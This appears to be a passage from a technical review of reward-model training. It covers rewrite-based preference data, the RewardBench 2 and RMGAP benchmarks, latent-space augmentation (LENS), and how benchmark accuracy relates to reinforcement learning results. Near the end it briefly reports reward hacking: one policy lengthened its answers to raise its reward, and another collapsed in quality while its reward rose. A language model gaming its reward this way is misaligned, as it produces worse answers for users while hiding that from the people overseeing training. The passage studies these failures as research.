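RM-Distiller is itself a form of rewriting, similar to CLAIR. GPT-4o writes its own answer, uses it to explain what is wrong with a rejected response, and then changes the rejected response as little as possible to fix the problem. In one example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list, and the edit changes `L[0]` to `L[-1]`. GPT-4o then scores both versions. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are its scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward model's, the main training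 loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \big[(r_w - r_l) - (s_w - s_l)\big]^2$$

The reward model therefore learns how much the edit improved the response, whereas the usual loss treats every pair as an equally clear preference. The program drops pairs with a small difference in score, which should remove many shallow rewrites. It also drops very small edits, so a strict threshold would exclude even the Python example. The reward model also continues to learn to write GPT-4o's answers, which helps it retain its knowledge of language. The table doesn't separate the improvement due to rewriting from the improvement due to these additions to the training.

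Crome outperforms plain training when tested on RewardBench 2, which is further evidence that edits can help on new prompts. Malik and colleagues built this benchmark from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. In most sections the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

However, some wrong answers in RewardBench 2 resemble degraded rewrites. For the factuality section, Malik and colleagues told models to make subtle factual errors in some responses. A reward model trained on similar errors may have an advantage there that it wouldn't have on accidental mistakes. This could partly explain Crome's lead on factuality.

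A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests whether a reward model adjusts to what the user wants. One example pairs a terse, formal definition of armed robbery with a casual, wordy one. The model should prefer the formal version when the user asks for a precise legal definition, and the casual one when the user needs an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose 8-billion-parameter versions score 78% to 84% on RewardBench 2, score only 68% to 70% on *RMGAP*.

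This benchmark could be a difficult test for rewrite-based data. RMBoost uses the same guideline for every prompt in a dataset, so its upgraded responses may teach a reward model that more complete answers are always better. Crome chooses the relevant qualities separately for each question, which might help. Both methods predate the benchmark.

### Changing representations instead of text

Rewriting also has to compete with methods that create new training examples without writing any text. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, propose LENS, which works on a language model's internal representation of each response. A small network compresses this representation into a short list of numbers, $z$, and another network, $g$, expands it again. LENS adds random noise, $\eta$, before expanding it:

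$$\hat{e} = g(z + \eta)$$

The result, $\hat{e}$, represents a slightly different response that nobody has written. Each new version keeps the original response's label, preferred or rejected. The reward model takes the representations as input, so it doesn't need the text.

As with edits, the size of the change matters. Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the noise can reduce the true difference in quality within a pair. This limit grows with the noise and with the error in expanding the compressed version. Labels are therefore most reliable when the original responses clearly differ in quality. In the experiments, a moderate amount of noise worked better than much more or much less.

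Tao and colleagues used their method, LENS, to expand 1,000 preference pairs eightfold. They had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the choices. On the HH-RLHF dataset, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score was 2.20 for LENS and 1.93 for the best text-based method. On Reddit summaries, the scores were 1.48 and 1.23. Generating the HH-RLHF data took 0.2 hours with LENS instead of 3.6.

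The text-based methods compared with LENS sampled ordinary responses and ranked them with a reward model or the language model itself. None used rewriting, so the results don't show that LENS would beat RMBoost or Crome. LENS also has no way to request a particular fault. If none of the original pairs contains a wrong date, small random changes are unlikely to teach a reward model to detect one. And a person can't read the new examples to check their labels.

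### From higher accuracy to better language models

There is good evidence that benchmark gains carry over to best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

Reinforcement learning results are harder to predict from a reward model's score. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 worked about equally well if they matched the language model. If the reward model started from a different model or was trained on a different kind of prompt, performance could drop sharply even when its score was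 high. Crome's improvement from 58.0% to 63.6% falls within the 49.8 to 68.5 range, so it might make little difference to reinforcement learning.

Other studies also find a weak connection between benchmark scores and training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top models and the results of training with them. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar accuracy on several benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, but the quality of a language model trained with one of them collapsed while its reward kept rising. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 between three benchmarks and the results of PPO, but those values are consistent with a ranking of six reward models, which would be too few to establish much.

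The kinds of errors a reward model makes may matter more than its error rate. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. For reinforcement learning, Crome's better performance on pairs where the correct response is shorter may therefore be more valuable than its higher average.

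Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain mathematically why some ranking errors hardly matter. In the simplest version of their analysis, the strength with which training pushes the language model towards response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar{r}\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes the response, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Suppose the average is 0.5, and the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 1 to two poor answers about the Suez Canal. If the language model writes the one with the year 1879 once in 1,000 attempts, the push towards it is 0.0005. If it writes the other, a vague answer, once in five attempts, the push is 0.1, or 200 times as strong.

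Training a reward model on responses deliberately degraded with wrong dates may raise its benchmark score but barely affect reinforcement learning if the language model almost never gets dates wrong. Edits that copy the language model's common faults should be more useful. Shang and colleagues also show that some reward errors can help, for example when an undeservedly low score keeps the language model from converging on a mediocre answer. They developed versions of ranking accuracy that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

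There is little direct evidence about language models trained with rewrite-based reward models. Zhou and colleagues report that RM-Distiller also improved reinforcement learning, but they tested the full method, which also uses scored margins and extra language training. Crome reduced attack success only slightly in best-of-N selection. CLAIR's gains came from training language models directly on the pairs, without a reward model.
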